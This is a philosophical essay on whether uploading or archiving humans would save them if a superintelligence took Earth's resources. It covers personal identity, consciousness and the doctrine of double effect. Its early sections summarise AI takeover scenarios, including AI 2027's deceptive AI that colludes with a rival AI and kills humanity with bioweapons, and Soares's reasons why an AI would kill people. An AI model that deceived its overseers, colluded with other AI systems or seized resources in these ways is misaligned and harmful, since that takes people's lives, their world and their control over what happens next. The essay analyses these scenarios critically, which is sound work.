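# Uploading or archiving humans before a superintelligence takes Earth's resources

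## What is proposed, and the moral tests it must pass

In debates about advanced AI, preservation means recording people's brains, or running computer versions of their minds, before or during a takeover of the planet by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on AI risk have long argued that such a system would have a use for matter, energy and space almost regardless of its goals, and that it would take even the sunlight, air and land that keep Earth habitable. A common forecast is that this resource acquisition would kill everyone. But a machine able to dismantle a planet could presumably also record the people living there, and a few writers have suggested that it might, because the records could have some value in trade or science, because it had some faint regard for the people, or because it concluded that morality requires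 it. Whether this would save anyone depends partly on what a person is, but answering that question would not be enough to settle whether it is permissible.

### Scans in recent writing on AI risk

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a detailed scenario of the coming years of AI with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using a system that its own safety staff suspect of working against them. That system's successor secretly agrees with its Chinese rival to design a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which both countries believe will keep the peace. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its industrial zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until it finds them too much of an obstacle. It then releases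 a dozen biological weapons that quietly infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Most people die within hours. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

The story doesn't mention reviving anyone. In its last paragraph, the scans are stored in a memory bank with the genomes of plants and animals. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like rooms and approve of everything they see. Kokotajlo and colleagues plainly count this as the end of humanity despite the scans. They don't argue for that view, and they hardly needed to in a forecast.

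The same possibility had come up two years earlier in an argument about probabilities. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argued that a superintelligence indifferent to people would kill them instead of ignoring them. Soares wrote that it could use the energy in the biosphere, and that even if it left the biosphere alone, Earth would freeze once it enclosed the sun or took it apart. It would also be safer killing people because they might build another superintelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the chance of a takeover killing billions was more like 50% than 99%. He thought sparing people would require so little of a superintelligence that even a very slight preference for their survival or death would decide the outcome.

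Soares conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he would not count building an improved imitation of us as sparing us. He seems to have meant something like the office creatures in *AI 2027*. He also agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he did not think people who ask why an AI would kill us have that possibility in mind.

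Another commenter argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. A warning that everyone will die should therefore be true, just as climate campaigners should not claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares answered that he saw no plausible continuation of humanity that avoided something he counted "pretty squarely as 'death'". He described a fire that consumes your body and the bodies of everyone you love, after which you go on to whatever afterlife is available. He counted restoration by aliens as one possible afterlife. He pointed out that most people profess belief in some kind of afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding a caveat.

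That comparison is a good defence of how he talks, but it does not settle whether the restored person would be you. Somebody who believes in heaven thinks the dead friend still exists. If a restored brain-state is an afterlife in that sense, the AI has taken people's bodies, their world and their say in the matter, but not quite their existence. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same essay, used "kill" in a sense that excludes cases where the AI preserves everyone's brains and later revives them.

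The disagreement resumed in 2024 over a slogan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, had published a communications strategy that asked companies and governments to prepare an "off-switch" for dangerous AI development. Matthew Barnett, a critic, summarized MIRI's case, in terms he expected it to quibble with, as ending in the claim that the AI would "kill literally everyone". Others in the discussion asked whether MIRI could defend the words "everyone" or "killed".

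One participant thought the question was idle, because most reasonable people who heard that the AI might keep some humans as brain scans, perhaps to treat them with arbitrary cruelty, would treat that as equivalent to "everyone will be killed (or worse)". One reply was that "killed" and "killed or worse" are different claims, and only the first was on the posters. Another was that most of the people who doubted that everyone would die thought humans might end up with a solar system or two and decent lives, and weren't thinking about scans. One of these doubters was willing to set aside a future in which people survived only as uploads for an AI to torment.

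Another participant noticed that "it may not literally kill everyone" could describe two outcomes. In one, brain-states are stored on a hard drive until a more competent alien buyer appears. In the other, the survivors of a violent coup live fairly normal lives under AI surveillance. The participant thought an ordinary listener would find the hard drive much more alarming, and not necessarily for bad reasons, which seems right. Nobody in the exchange defended the hard drive as survival. Still, "everyone is killed" describes it fairly only if being stored, and being rebuilt from storage, don't count as staying alive. Those who wanted to treat the scans as equivalent to death were relying on their audience to assume this.

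### Moravec's machine successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had explored most of these ideas decades earlier and was much more optimistic about them. His article *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that models that layer, and checks the program's signals against those of the living tissue. The patient can switch the simulation in and out with a button, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the modelled cells and moves down to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the body goes into spasms and dies. The patient, whose thinking was never interrupted, opens a new pair of eyes. Moravec added that the program could be stored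 on tape as insurance against accidents, and that the method ought to work for dolphins and elephants too.

Unlike the patient who volunteered for the operation, the people considered in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) never had it. Moravec thought machine minds would come to relate to us as we relate to bacteria. But humans sometimes think about a particular bacterium under a microscope, and a machine might likewise recall a particular human from the distant past. With enough effort, the recollection would include the person's whole body, thoughts and feelings, and the person would be "as alive there as anywhere". The machine would sometimes aim for accuracy and sometimes embellish.

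Moravec at one point preferred a kind of treaty for living humans. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) proposed keeping Earth for biological people, who could improve their health and lengthen their lives within broadly human limits. Anyone could become a machine, but would give up legal standing as a human, the vote and the right to live on Earth in return for a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

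Four years later, *The Senses Have no Future* (Moravec, 1997) described how the reserve fails. Machine minds spread outward at nearly the speed of light, converting everything they meet into computing material and memorising the old universe as they consume it. They absorb old space probes, geological wonders and whole alien biospheres, whose inhabitants carry on as simulations without noticing. The robots guarding Earth cannot stop the machine minds from converting them too, but perhaps they also continue, defending a simulated Earth full of simulated humans. Moravec thought that absorbed beings would be safer than before and have more future ahead of them, since they would now belong to very powerful patrons. This is the most optimistic form of the proposal, in which the superintelligence takes everything and everyone is fine. In that passage, Moravec treats it as obvious that the simulated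 people are the same people as the originals, and gives no argument for it.

### Four questions that separate the versions

These stories differ in ways that matter morally: whether the AI scans people before or after they die, whether it only stores the result or runs it, whether the person agreed, and what sort of world the running version gets.

| Version | Timing of the scan | Stored or run | Consent | World |
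|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | After death | Stored | No | None unless the AI revives someone |
| Soares, sale to aliens | Unspecified | Stored, then up to the buyer | No | Up to the buyer |
| Moravec, 1997 | As the wave consumes the body | Run | No, and nobody notices | A simulated continuation of the old one |
| Moravec, 1992 | None; reconstruction long after death | Run, many times over | No | Replays of history, some embellished |
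| Moravec, 1989 | During life, layer by layer | Run, with stored backups | Yes | A new body in the existing world |
| Moravec, 1993 | Unspecified | Run | Yes | Space, with Earth off limits |

Which act does the harm depends on whether the scan comes before or after death. In *AI 2027*, the poison does the harm and the scan comes afterward, so the scan neither contributes to the killing nor excuses it. In Moravec's 1997 version, the recording and the destruction are one process, so whether anybody is killed depends entirely on what the recording achieves. But the line between before and after death is not perfectly sharp. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, point out that doctors' idea of death has changed as they have become better at reviving people. They describe a stricter standard, information-theoretic death, which occurs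 only when the information that made up the personality is irreversibly lost. By that standard, a person whom the AI poisons and promptly scans has not died yet and may never die.

The difference between storing a mind and running it is easy to underrate, because a stored mind would not notice that it wasn't running. Moravec remarked that a mind on tape could be read into a blank computer after an accident, minus the experiences since the copy. That is reassuring if somebody eventually reads the tape, but otherwise only the recording remains.

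Most of the cases in the table fail the test of consent. Only the surgical patient and the emigrant to space choose what happens to them, and neither case involves an AI taking Earth. The world an upload would live in ranges from a seamless continuation of ordinary life to whatever an alien buyer or a curious researcher chooses to provide. Being run is not a benefit in itself, since the cruelties raised in the 2024 dispute require a running mind. An archived mind is at least safe from them until somebody starts it.

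A scan is a record of a brain's structure and state, intended to be detailed enough to rebuild the mind from it. A scan is destructive if making it destroys the brain. An archive is a stored scan that nobody is running. An upload is a running computer emulation built from a scan of a particular person's brain. Preservation covers all three. The alternative is sparing, which means leaving living humans and a habitable Earth in place. Moravec's replays of long-dead people are, strictly, none of these, because his machines would infer the past from surviving traces without ever having scanned the person.

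### Why a moral superintelligence might do it too

Consensus-1 cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects, so nobody expects it to behave well. But even a superintelligence that did whatever was truly best might displace humans.

Good lives need matter and energy, and human bodies, together with the farms, oceans and atmosphere that support them, use both wastefully. The same material, arranged as computers, might support far more minds with lives at least as good. If what matters morally is the total amount of good, then leaving Earth as it is forgoes nearly all the good it could support, and a machine that cared only about goodness would have a strong reason to convert it into computers. Nick Bostrom's scenario of a universe converted to pleasure is the extreme version of this argument.

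Moravec estimated in 1992 that storing a human brain would take less than 10¹⁵ bits, and that storing a person with a body and immediate surroundings would take about 10¹⁸. At a hundred atoms per bit, which he considered conservative, Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms could store something like 10³⁰ people with their surroundings, compared with about eight billion people alive now. In 1997 he reached a much higher estimate using the Bekenstein bound, a theoretical limit on how much information matter can hold. By that estimate, the matter of one human body could hold the efficiently encoded biospheres of a thousand galaxies.

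These figures measure how many minds could be stored in memory, not how many could think at once, which would depend on energy and on getting rid of heat. The argument only needs the ratio to be large, so a true ratio smaller by many powers of ten would barely affect it. But it also needs the moral premise that good adds up across lives and that new lives can make up for lost ones.

An AI that accepted that premise might preserve people because scans are small, and storing one of everyone alive would take up almost none of the available memory. But the premise gives the scans no special standing. Some utilitarians think that creating new people, better adapted to life and less prone to suffering, would do more good than bringing back the dead, and Turchin and Chernyakov list this view among the things that could prevent a future resurrection. An AI that held it might keep the archive for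 its historical interest and use the computers to run new people instead.

The moral truth, if there is one, may also involve more than the total amount of value. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that AIs trained on human culture may well come to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI would feel no urge to create humans if there were none, but it would leave humans alone because they are already here. This is a fairly hopeful prediction about psychology, but it describes a kind of value that the argument from totals leaves out.

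### The moral tests

People who reject the bare argument from totals usually still accept that some harms are permissible when enough is at stake. The doctrine of double effect tries to say which. It holds that causing a foreseen but unintended harm can be permissible where causing the same harm intentionally is not, and philosophers commonly trace it to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. The traditional statement has four conditions:

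1. The act is not wrong in itself, apart from the harm it causes.
2. The agent intends the good effect and merely foresees the harm.
3. The harm is not the means by which the agent gets the good.
4. The good is great enough to justify the harm.

A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing the blast will also kill people in the houses next door, may satisfy all four. The pilot would not satisfy them by bombing the houses to frighten the enemy into surrender, even if the same people died and the war ended on the same day, because that plan depends on their deaths.

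The reasons Soares gives for an AI to kill us fall on both sides of the doctrine of double effect's line between intended harms and side effects. If the AI takes the sun's energy and Earth freezes, the deaths are a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if everyone had moved away beforehand. If it kills people so that they cannot build a rival, it aims at them directly, as does Consensus-1 when it clears them off land it wants. An AI that scans people to get them out of the way could truthfully say that it intends their absence and not their deaths, if they really do continue as uploads. The doctrine has long had difficulty with whether an agent can intend to remove someone's body without intending to kill them, and scanning makes that difficulty worse.

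The fourth condition is proportionality. Many modern statements add necessity, which requires that no less harmful permissible act would achieve the same good. The two are easily confused, but an act can meet one and fail the other. Suppose that destroying the weapons factory would shorten the war by months, and that a daytime raid would kill ten neighbours while an equally effective night raid would kill none. The daytime raid may be proportionate, since the good outweighs ten deaths, but it is unnecessary. If the factory instead makes buttons and cannot be destroyed without killing the neighbours, then killing them is necessary to destroy it but wildly disproportionate to the good achieved.

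Preservation bears on proportionality because it may reduce the harm, but it doesn't make taking Earth necessary. If an AI could get practically the same good while leaving people where they are, taking Earth fails the necessity test however good the scans are. A participant in the 2024 dispute came close to this point by arguing that any preference strong enough to make an AI save human brain-states should also be strong enough to make it keep the humans, particularly since the humans would strongly prefer that.

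Besides double effect, which is about when a harm is permissible, two further ideas concern which considerations may be weighed at all. The first is the side-constraint, Robert Nozick's term for a right that limits what anyone may do to a person, even for a greater good. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients, and they think the same when there are six. If people have such a right against compulsory scanning, showing that the scanning would produce more good overall is not enough to justify it. Philosophers disagree about whether such rights give way when the stakes are enormous, as they would be with a superintelligence that had a galaxy to fill.

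A person-affecting view says that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. On the usual version, failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody and makes nothing worse, because no one misses out. This removes most of the force of the argument from totals, since 10³⁰ possible minds have no complaint if the AI never makes them. The view does not by itself forbid the takeover, but it shifts attention to what the AI does to and for the people who already exist. On such a view, uploading could make up for a great deal if the upload really is the same person, but for very little if it is a new person with the same memories.

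That leaves three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether preservation avoids death. If a person continues to exist as their upload, perhaps nobody dies; otherwise the archive is an unusually detailed memorial. The second is whether preservation makes the harm proportionate. People who survive a scan could still lose their bodies, their planet and any control over what happens next, and people who do not survive it might still leave behind something of value. The third is whether it respects people's rights. Moravec describes a surgical patient who tests each layer of the simulation before the surgeon makes it permanent, but nobody asks for the consent of the people in the path of his expanding wave.

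## The view that an upload is the same person and nobody dies

The survival view holds that a person continues to exist as their upload. If this is right, a superintelligence that destroys everyone's brains by scanning them, but starts an upload of each person before it takes the planet apart, has killed nobody. Moravec took this view for granted when he described machine minds absorbing whole planets. A defender of the view has to show that an upload would be conscious, and that it would be the person who was scanned rather than somebody new with the same memories. The arguments that an upload would be conscious are considerably better than the arguments that it would be the same person.

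### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Some philosophers hold biological theories of consciousness, on which only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, that is, on which parts affect which others and how, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious too. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but says that nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no difference in principle that would favour neurons.

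Chalmers's main argument begins with tiny robots entering the brain of a conscious man called Dave. A robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns how it responds to its inputs, and replaces it. The neighbouring neurons still receive the signals they would have received, so the rest of the brain works as before and Dave talks and acts as he would have done. The robots repeat this until no neurons are left. Chalmers calls the result a functional isomorph of the original brain, a system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern. He assumes that such a system is possible, which requires that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron contributes to how the brain works.

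Dave was conscious at the start. During the replacement, his experience either vanishes suddenly, fades gradually or stays as it was.

If experience vanishes when the robots replace one particular component, we can rerun the case with the robots replacing that component in ten smaller pieces. Experience then either fades across the pieces or vanishes at one of them, which the robots can divide again. Repeating this leads either to fading or to a single neuron (or part of one) whose replacement turns a rich experience into nothing while the rest of the brain carries on unchanged. Chalmers thinks the second outcome is extremely unlikely. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, quotes Chalmers's earlier complaint that it would imply "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature".

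Fading is harder to dismiss. In Mogensen's retelling, Dave is watching a noisy basketball game between teams in bright red and yellow. If his experience is fading, halfway through the process he sees tepid pink and murky brown, and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. But his brain still produces the same behaviour, so he reports that the colours are glaring and the crowd is deafening. He notices nothing wrong, and on a functional account of belief he believes what he is saying. He would be rational and attentive but hugely mistaken about his own experience, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. The remaining option is that experience persists throughout and the finished silicon brain is conscious.

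Chalmers allows that small changes might add up to a large one, but argues that each way this could happen is implausible. His argument is easy to confuse with a worse one. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives a common version of the worse argument, in which replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so replacing all of them one by one makes no difference either. The same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left.

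Mogensen still sees a way to resist the argument. Suppose that an experience is one pattern of activity spread across the brain, as some neuroscientists believe, and that only brain tissue can host it. As silicon replaces tissue, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity, because no exact number of neurons makes something a brain. Partway through, there would be no fact of the matter about whether Dave is conscious. This avoids the conclusion that he mistakes a dim experience for a bright one, or that replacing a single neuron ends his consciousness. But it requires accepting that it can be indeterminate whether somebody is having any experience at all, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, reject. Mogensen claims only to have exposed weaknesses in the argument.

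Mogensen credits Ned Block with pointing out another weakness. Chalmers says the half-replaced Dave has no malfunction because all his parts still do their jobs. This assumes that doing those jobs is enough for a mind to be in working order, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right, but their belief would be weak evidence of consciousness. The silicon replacements are built to behave like the originals, so people would be convinced whether or not their friends and relatives still had experiences.

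All of this concerns slow replacement in a living brain, whereas a superintelligence short of time would destroy the brain and build the upload from a scan. The difference hardly matters for consciousness. If the silicon brain is conscious because of how its parts are organised, then anything with the same organisation is conscious too, however it was made. Chalmers compares consciousness to computation, since a simulated computer really computes, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Biological theorists will reject the comparison, as does Wang (2026), who holds that consciousness depends too closely on its concrete physical conditions for any transfer of structure to sustain it. But anyone convinced by the argument from gradual replacement has no obvious reason to deny that an upload made by scanning is conscious.

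### Why a conscious upload might still be someone else

Two beings can have the same organisation without being the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. Killing Chalmers would still end his life, even if the twin survived. Anyone who claims that an upload is the same person therefore needs to explain what makes a person continue to exist over time.

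Psychological theories of personal identity are the natural basis for this view. They hold that a person persists through a chain of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits, in which earlier mental states help cause later ones. Direct connections can be lost over time, so the theories rely on overlapping ones. In an example from Thomas Reid, a general remembers being a young officer, and the officer remembered his boyhood, but the general has forgotten it. The officer's memories still link the general to the boy. An accurate upload would have your memories and intentions because the scan copied them from you. If that causal route is good enough, the chain continues and you survive as the upload.

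Whether an upload is the same person may depend on whether the body is copied along with the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a dispute over this. Some argue that an emulation would need its original body, because a different one might make learned abilities useless. Others reply that lasting identity lies in long-term memory and personality, which the brain stores, while the rest of the body mostly contributes passing states such as moods. A superintelligence could presumably simulate the body too, so this is a smaller obstacle for it than for a human laboratory.

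Closest-continuer theories hold that you survive as whichever later being is most closely related to you, if the relation is close enough. If the scan destroys your brain, the upload is the best candidate and is therefore you, but if your brain survives, your living body is the better candidate and the upload is someone else. This matches what many people would say about both cases, but it makes your survival depend on what happens to a different body, which some find unacceptable. It also makes the timing of your body's death matter. If a superintelligence ran your upload for a week before killing your body, the upload would be someone else for that week and would have to become you when the body died. If it started two identical uploads from one destructive scan, neither would be the closest, and you would apparently not survive, though either one alone would have been you.

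### From slow replacement to instant replacement

Chalmers offers a more direct argument for survival. He imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months, and calls the person after *n* months Daveₙ. It is natural to think that Daveₙ₊₁ is always the same person as Daveₙ. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so Dave₁₀₀, who is entirely silicon, is Dave.

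Anyone who denies this must say that one of the operations kills Dave. The surgeons could then break that operation into smaller ones, until the objector has to say that swapping a single neuron can kill a person. If it can, we might all have died already without noticing, because neurons die in everyone's brain. The objector could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies little by little. But then the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain may be slowly killing everyone too.

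Chalmers acknowledges that this argument, unlike the one about consciousness, resembles the paradox of the heap, but he has another reason for accepting its conclusion. If Dave stays awake, his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, forming a single stream throughout the process. Chalmers thinks this is an extremely strong basis for saying that one person has continued.

He then imagines a faster replacement. If Dave can survive one lasting years, it is hard to see why he would not survive one lasting hours, minutes, or seconds. In the extreme case, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. If Dave survives that, he can presumably survive a scan that destroys his brain and starts an upload.

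The trouble is in the last step, when the surgeons replace everything at once. At every earlier stage, a mostly old brain takes in a few new parts, but here no old brain is left to take them in. Chalmers regards this as the pessimist's best reply. It fits common judgments about the ship of Theseus. Most people say that the ship remains the same if its owners replace its planks one by one, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers doubts how much we can learn about people from ships, though, since the question about the ship may be partly about how we use words.

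Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the speed of replacement can't affect whether a person survives. They calculate that a round-the-clock replacement lasting 100 days would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, and one lasting a day would have to replace a million. If faster rates kill and slower rates don't, then either some tiny increase in speed makes the difference, or a range of speeds produces a blend of the old person and a new one. Yet all these procedures are assumed to produce the same brain, down to the last atom. They argue similarly about distance. Even in gradual replacement, a substitute sits some microns away from its neuron, so building the new brain across the room differs only in degree. They conclude that a person survives both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or neither, and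 they favour survival, since people already treat two copies of a book as the same book.

The comparison to a book supports this view less than its supporters suppose. If you burn one of two copies, the text survives but that copy is gone, and the dispute is about whether a person is more like the text or the copy. The absence of a sharp cut-off doesn't settle much either, because many real differences lack one.

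Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, explains why the speed of replacement might matter. A persisting object largely causes its own later states, a relation that philosophers call immanent causation. If a garage replaces your car's parts over several years, you still have your car, but if it discards them all overnight and assembles the same model from new parts, you have a new one. Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. Replacing one part per unit leaves 97 established parts to produce the object's next state, replacing ten per unit leaves 70, and replacing all of them at once leaves none. So slow replacement gives you one brain that gradually turns into silicon, whereas instant replacement and scanning destroy one brain and start another. On the version of the psychological view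 that Weber considers standard, a person survives only if their mental life continues in the same hardware, so someone who is scanned dies.

The three units of time are a stipulation. Nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would take to become an established part of a brain, so the model can't be used to work out how slow replacement needs to be. But Weber doesn't need an exact threshold to conclude that instant replacement is too fast, and he is willing to accept borderline cases. His argument seems the stronger one here. Gradual replacement gives good support to the claim that Moravec's surgical patient survives, but much less to the claim that people whose brains a robot slices up survive. A superintelligence that can dismantle a planet could probably spend 100 days on each person's brain, and if it wanted to avoid killing anyone, it would have reason to choose the slower method.

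### Parfit's fallback

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* that even if the scanned person does not strictly survive, this might matter much less than it seems. He imagines a machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and another that builds a replica on Mars. Some people think this is a fast way to travel, and others think it kills the traveller. In a later version, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks on a screen to his replica, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. The two are plainly different people. Parfit nevertheless thought the dying man's prospects "about as good as ordinary survival", while most of us would think them almost as bad as ordinary death.

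He argued for this with another case, in which surgeons divide his brain and transplant the halves into the bodies of his two identical brothers. People have survived with only half a working brain, so he would survive if only one transplant worked. But if both transplants work, two people wake up remembering his life. They are not each other, so they can't both be him, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Perhaps, strictly speaking, he no longer exists. But, Parfit asked, "how could a double success be a failure?" He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness. Unlike identity, these can hold between one person and two later people.

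Parfit gave a more general argument in *The Unimportance of Identity*. If people have no souls, then a person's continued existence just consists in facts about a body and a mental life. Once you know all those facts, asking whether the resulting person is really you is asking how to use words, like asking whether a stereo with half its components replaced is the same stereo. Parfit thought the answer to such a question could not be what matters. Mark Johnston objected that the lower-level facts might matter because they add up to a person's survival. He also thought Parfit's reasoning would make everything worthless, since everything consists of particles that have no importance on their own. Parfit replied that he had a closer relation in mind, since somebody who knew the bodily and mental facts and understood the concept of a person could work out who survived, but nobody could work it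 out from facts about the particles. This answers the point about particles, but it does less to show that people are wrong to value their survival as a whole.

On Parfit's view, a defender of preservation can admit that the scan ends each person's existence and still say that most of what that person had reason to want from staying alive continues. Parfit also discussed people who would keep an irreversibly unconscious patient's heart beating because stopping it would be killing. He replied that if the heartbeat doesn't matter in itself, it can't come to matter just because stopping it is called "killing". Someone accused of killing eight billion people by uploading them could answer in much the same way.

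But the divided brain case isn't enough to show that a person survives uploading. Each of the resulting people has half of the original brain, so their memories still have something like the normal cause, whereas an upload has none of the original brain. The defender must add that any cause of the memories is enough, which Weber's preferred theory denies.

Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, agrees with Parfit that personal identity is not what matters, but does not find this reassuring. He wants to know whether he will be the one having the upload's experiences, and nobody has a theory of what makes an experience his. The upload would feel certain of being him whether or not it was. Parfit would say that once we know how the upload is continuous with the original person, there is nothing further to find out, though he admitted that this is hard to accept about oneself.

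### Hayworth's case for preserving brains

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) wants people to have their brains preserved so that later generations can upload them. He tells of a man with an aneurysm whose doctor proposes cooling him to 10°C and stopping his blood flow for an hour. His neurons would also stop communicating. The man decides that no mind could survive this, refuses the operation and dies. The operation is real, and patients who have it go on to lead normal lives.

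A person can survive an operation in which the brain is cooled until its activity stops completely. This helps the survival view, because it means survival doesn't require the unbroken stream of consciousness that Chalmers used to support gradual uploading. But the patient still has the same brain afterwards, so the operation is no evidence about what happens when the original brain is gone.

Hayworth's argument relies on a distinction between two selves. The memory self is everything a person has learned, including facts, skills, habits and ways of perceiving, which the brain stores in its wiring. The point-of-view self is whatever is active in consciousness at the moment. People tend to identify with the point-of-view self, but Hayworth thinks it is tiny and hardly differs from one person to another. He says his own happiness is more like his friend John's happiness than like his own sadness.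 The point-of-view self is also bad at noticing losses. Some stroke patients lose awareness of the left side of their world and don't realise it. Clive Wearing, whose brain damage destroyed his memories of past events, can play the piano as if nothing were missing and then write in his notebook that he has just become conscious for the first time. Hayworth concludes that the memory self is what makes people unique, and that an upload would keep it.

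These cases are good evidence that feeling continuous is a poor guide to what has survived, but weaker evidence that having the right memories is enough to be the same person. Nobody thinks Wearing died when he lost the memories of his own life, although Hayworth could reply that Wearing kept many of his skills.

Hayworth also imagines a researcher who plans to make a perfect copy of John and then jab one of the two with a pin. Before the copying, John says it doesn't matter which one is jabbed. Once the copy exists, the John chosen for the jab is frightened and the other is relieved. Hayworth attributes these reactions to an instinct that evolved when nobody had copies. A critic could answer that there are now two people and only one of them is about to be hurt.

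He says each of us can decide which self is the true one, and he doesn't claim that neuroscience can settle the question. In his view, somebody who chooses the point-of-view self should regard personal death as meaningless, since everyone shares that self. This position is comfortable for a volunteer but strange for a machine that uploads people without asking, because what would count as their survival depends partly on which self they choose.

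Taveira (2025) defends the view more firmly in *From Carbon to Silicon*, a philosophy thesis at the California Institute of Technology. Taveira imagines a crash victim with hours to live. Doctors can upload the victim's mind to a supercomputer that would control a new body, or they can transplant the brain itself, which is dangerous. Taveira recommends the upload, arguing that personal identity consists in functional and psychological continuity. This is a bold choice, since a transplant would preserve the original brain. But someone who thought uploading only probably meant survival might still prefer it to an operation likely to fail. It would be more revealing to ask what the victim should choose if both procedures were perfectly safe.

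### Chalmers's hesitation

Chalmers leans towards psychological theories, is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would happily undergo it. He is instinctively optimistic about destructive uploading too, but unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. He hesitates partly because an upload made without harming the original would seem to be someone else, which is the starting point of the copy view.

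Gäb is less confident than Chalmers but still thinks you should probably upload, because he imagines a reader who is dying in hospital and has nothing to lose. Taveira's crash victim is in the same position. Most people in the way of a superintelligence would not be dying before it arrived. An uncertain chance of survival is a good offer for them only if the machine would otherwise kill them, and in that case the machine has created the danger that makes its offer attractive.

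### What follows if the survival view is true

If an upload is the same person, then scanning and running everybody relocates people by force but doesn't kill them. A delay between the scan and the upload's first run makes little difference. Chalmers thinks an optimist could regard someone rebuilt from records as waking from a long coma. On that view, even the people Consensus-1 poisons in *AI 2027* might come back, but only if somebody ran their scans.

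*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a study of expert opinion on long-term preservation, points out that running on a system controlled by someone who may not care about your interests is more worrying if you think the upload would be you. Whatever the superintelligence did to the upload would then happen to the person who used to live on Earth, rather than to somebody else as on the copy view, and that person may have no way to leave.

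## The view that the person dies and a copy takes their place

On the copy view, a scan that destroys someone's brain kills them. The upload is a new person with the dead person's memories or, if computers can't be conscious, not a person. Chalmers leans against this view, but he gives the simplest argument for it, which begins with a scan that does no damage.

### If the original had lived

Suppose a machine scanned Dave yesterday without hurting him and started an upload. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's body. He naturally thinks that he is Dave and that DigiDave is an offshoot, and most people would agree that Dave's house and friends are still his. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but not those. The argument then runs:

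1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because DigiDave comes about in the same way in both cases, and the only difference is what happens to a body somewhere else. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, replying to Chalmers, finds this close to obvious. John Danaher, reviewing the exchange for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, quotes Pigliucci asking how we could deny that in the destructive case "we just committed suicide (or murder, as the case may be)". Danaher complains that Chalmers had already made the argument and that Pigliucci ignores gradual replacement. Both complaints are fair, but neither shows that a person survives uploading when a machine slices up their brain.

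A defender of the survival view has to reject one of the premises. Closest-continuer theories reject the second, which makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to another body. The philosopher Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, shows how extreme this dependence can be. On one common version, you survive as whoever inherits your psychology, provided that only one being does. A harmless scan followed by an upload creates two such beings, so it ends your existence. If Martians did this to Olson as he was writing, he would cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new being with his body and false memories would finish it. The defender can add that you stay with your body whenever it survives. But then bodily continuity determines your survival if your body survives and is irrelevant if it doesn't, and Olson can find no reason for this difference except that it avoids an embarrassing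 result.

Rejecting the first premise means saying that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so the two must be one person, even if one is asleep while the other is playing chess. Chalmers favours a different reply, which treats the case like Parfit's divided brain. On this view, Dave is identical to neither of them but survives as both, and survival is what matters. Chalmers admits that this makes it awkward to explain why only one of them should keep the house. Danaher, in another IEET essay, calls this reply a stretch, because BioDave is simply the original Dave with a new name and has kept his whole brain.

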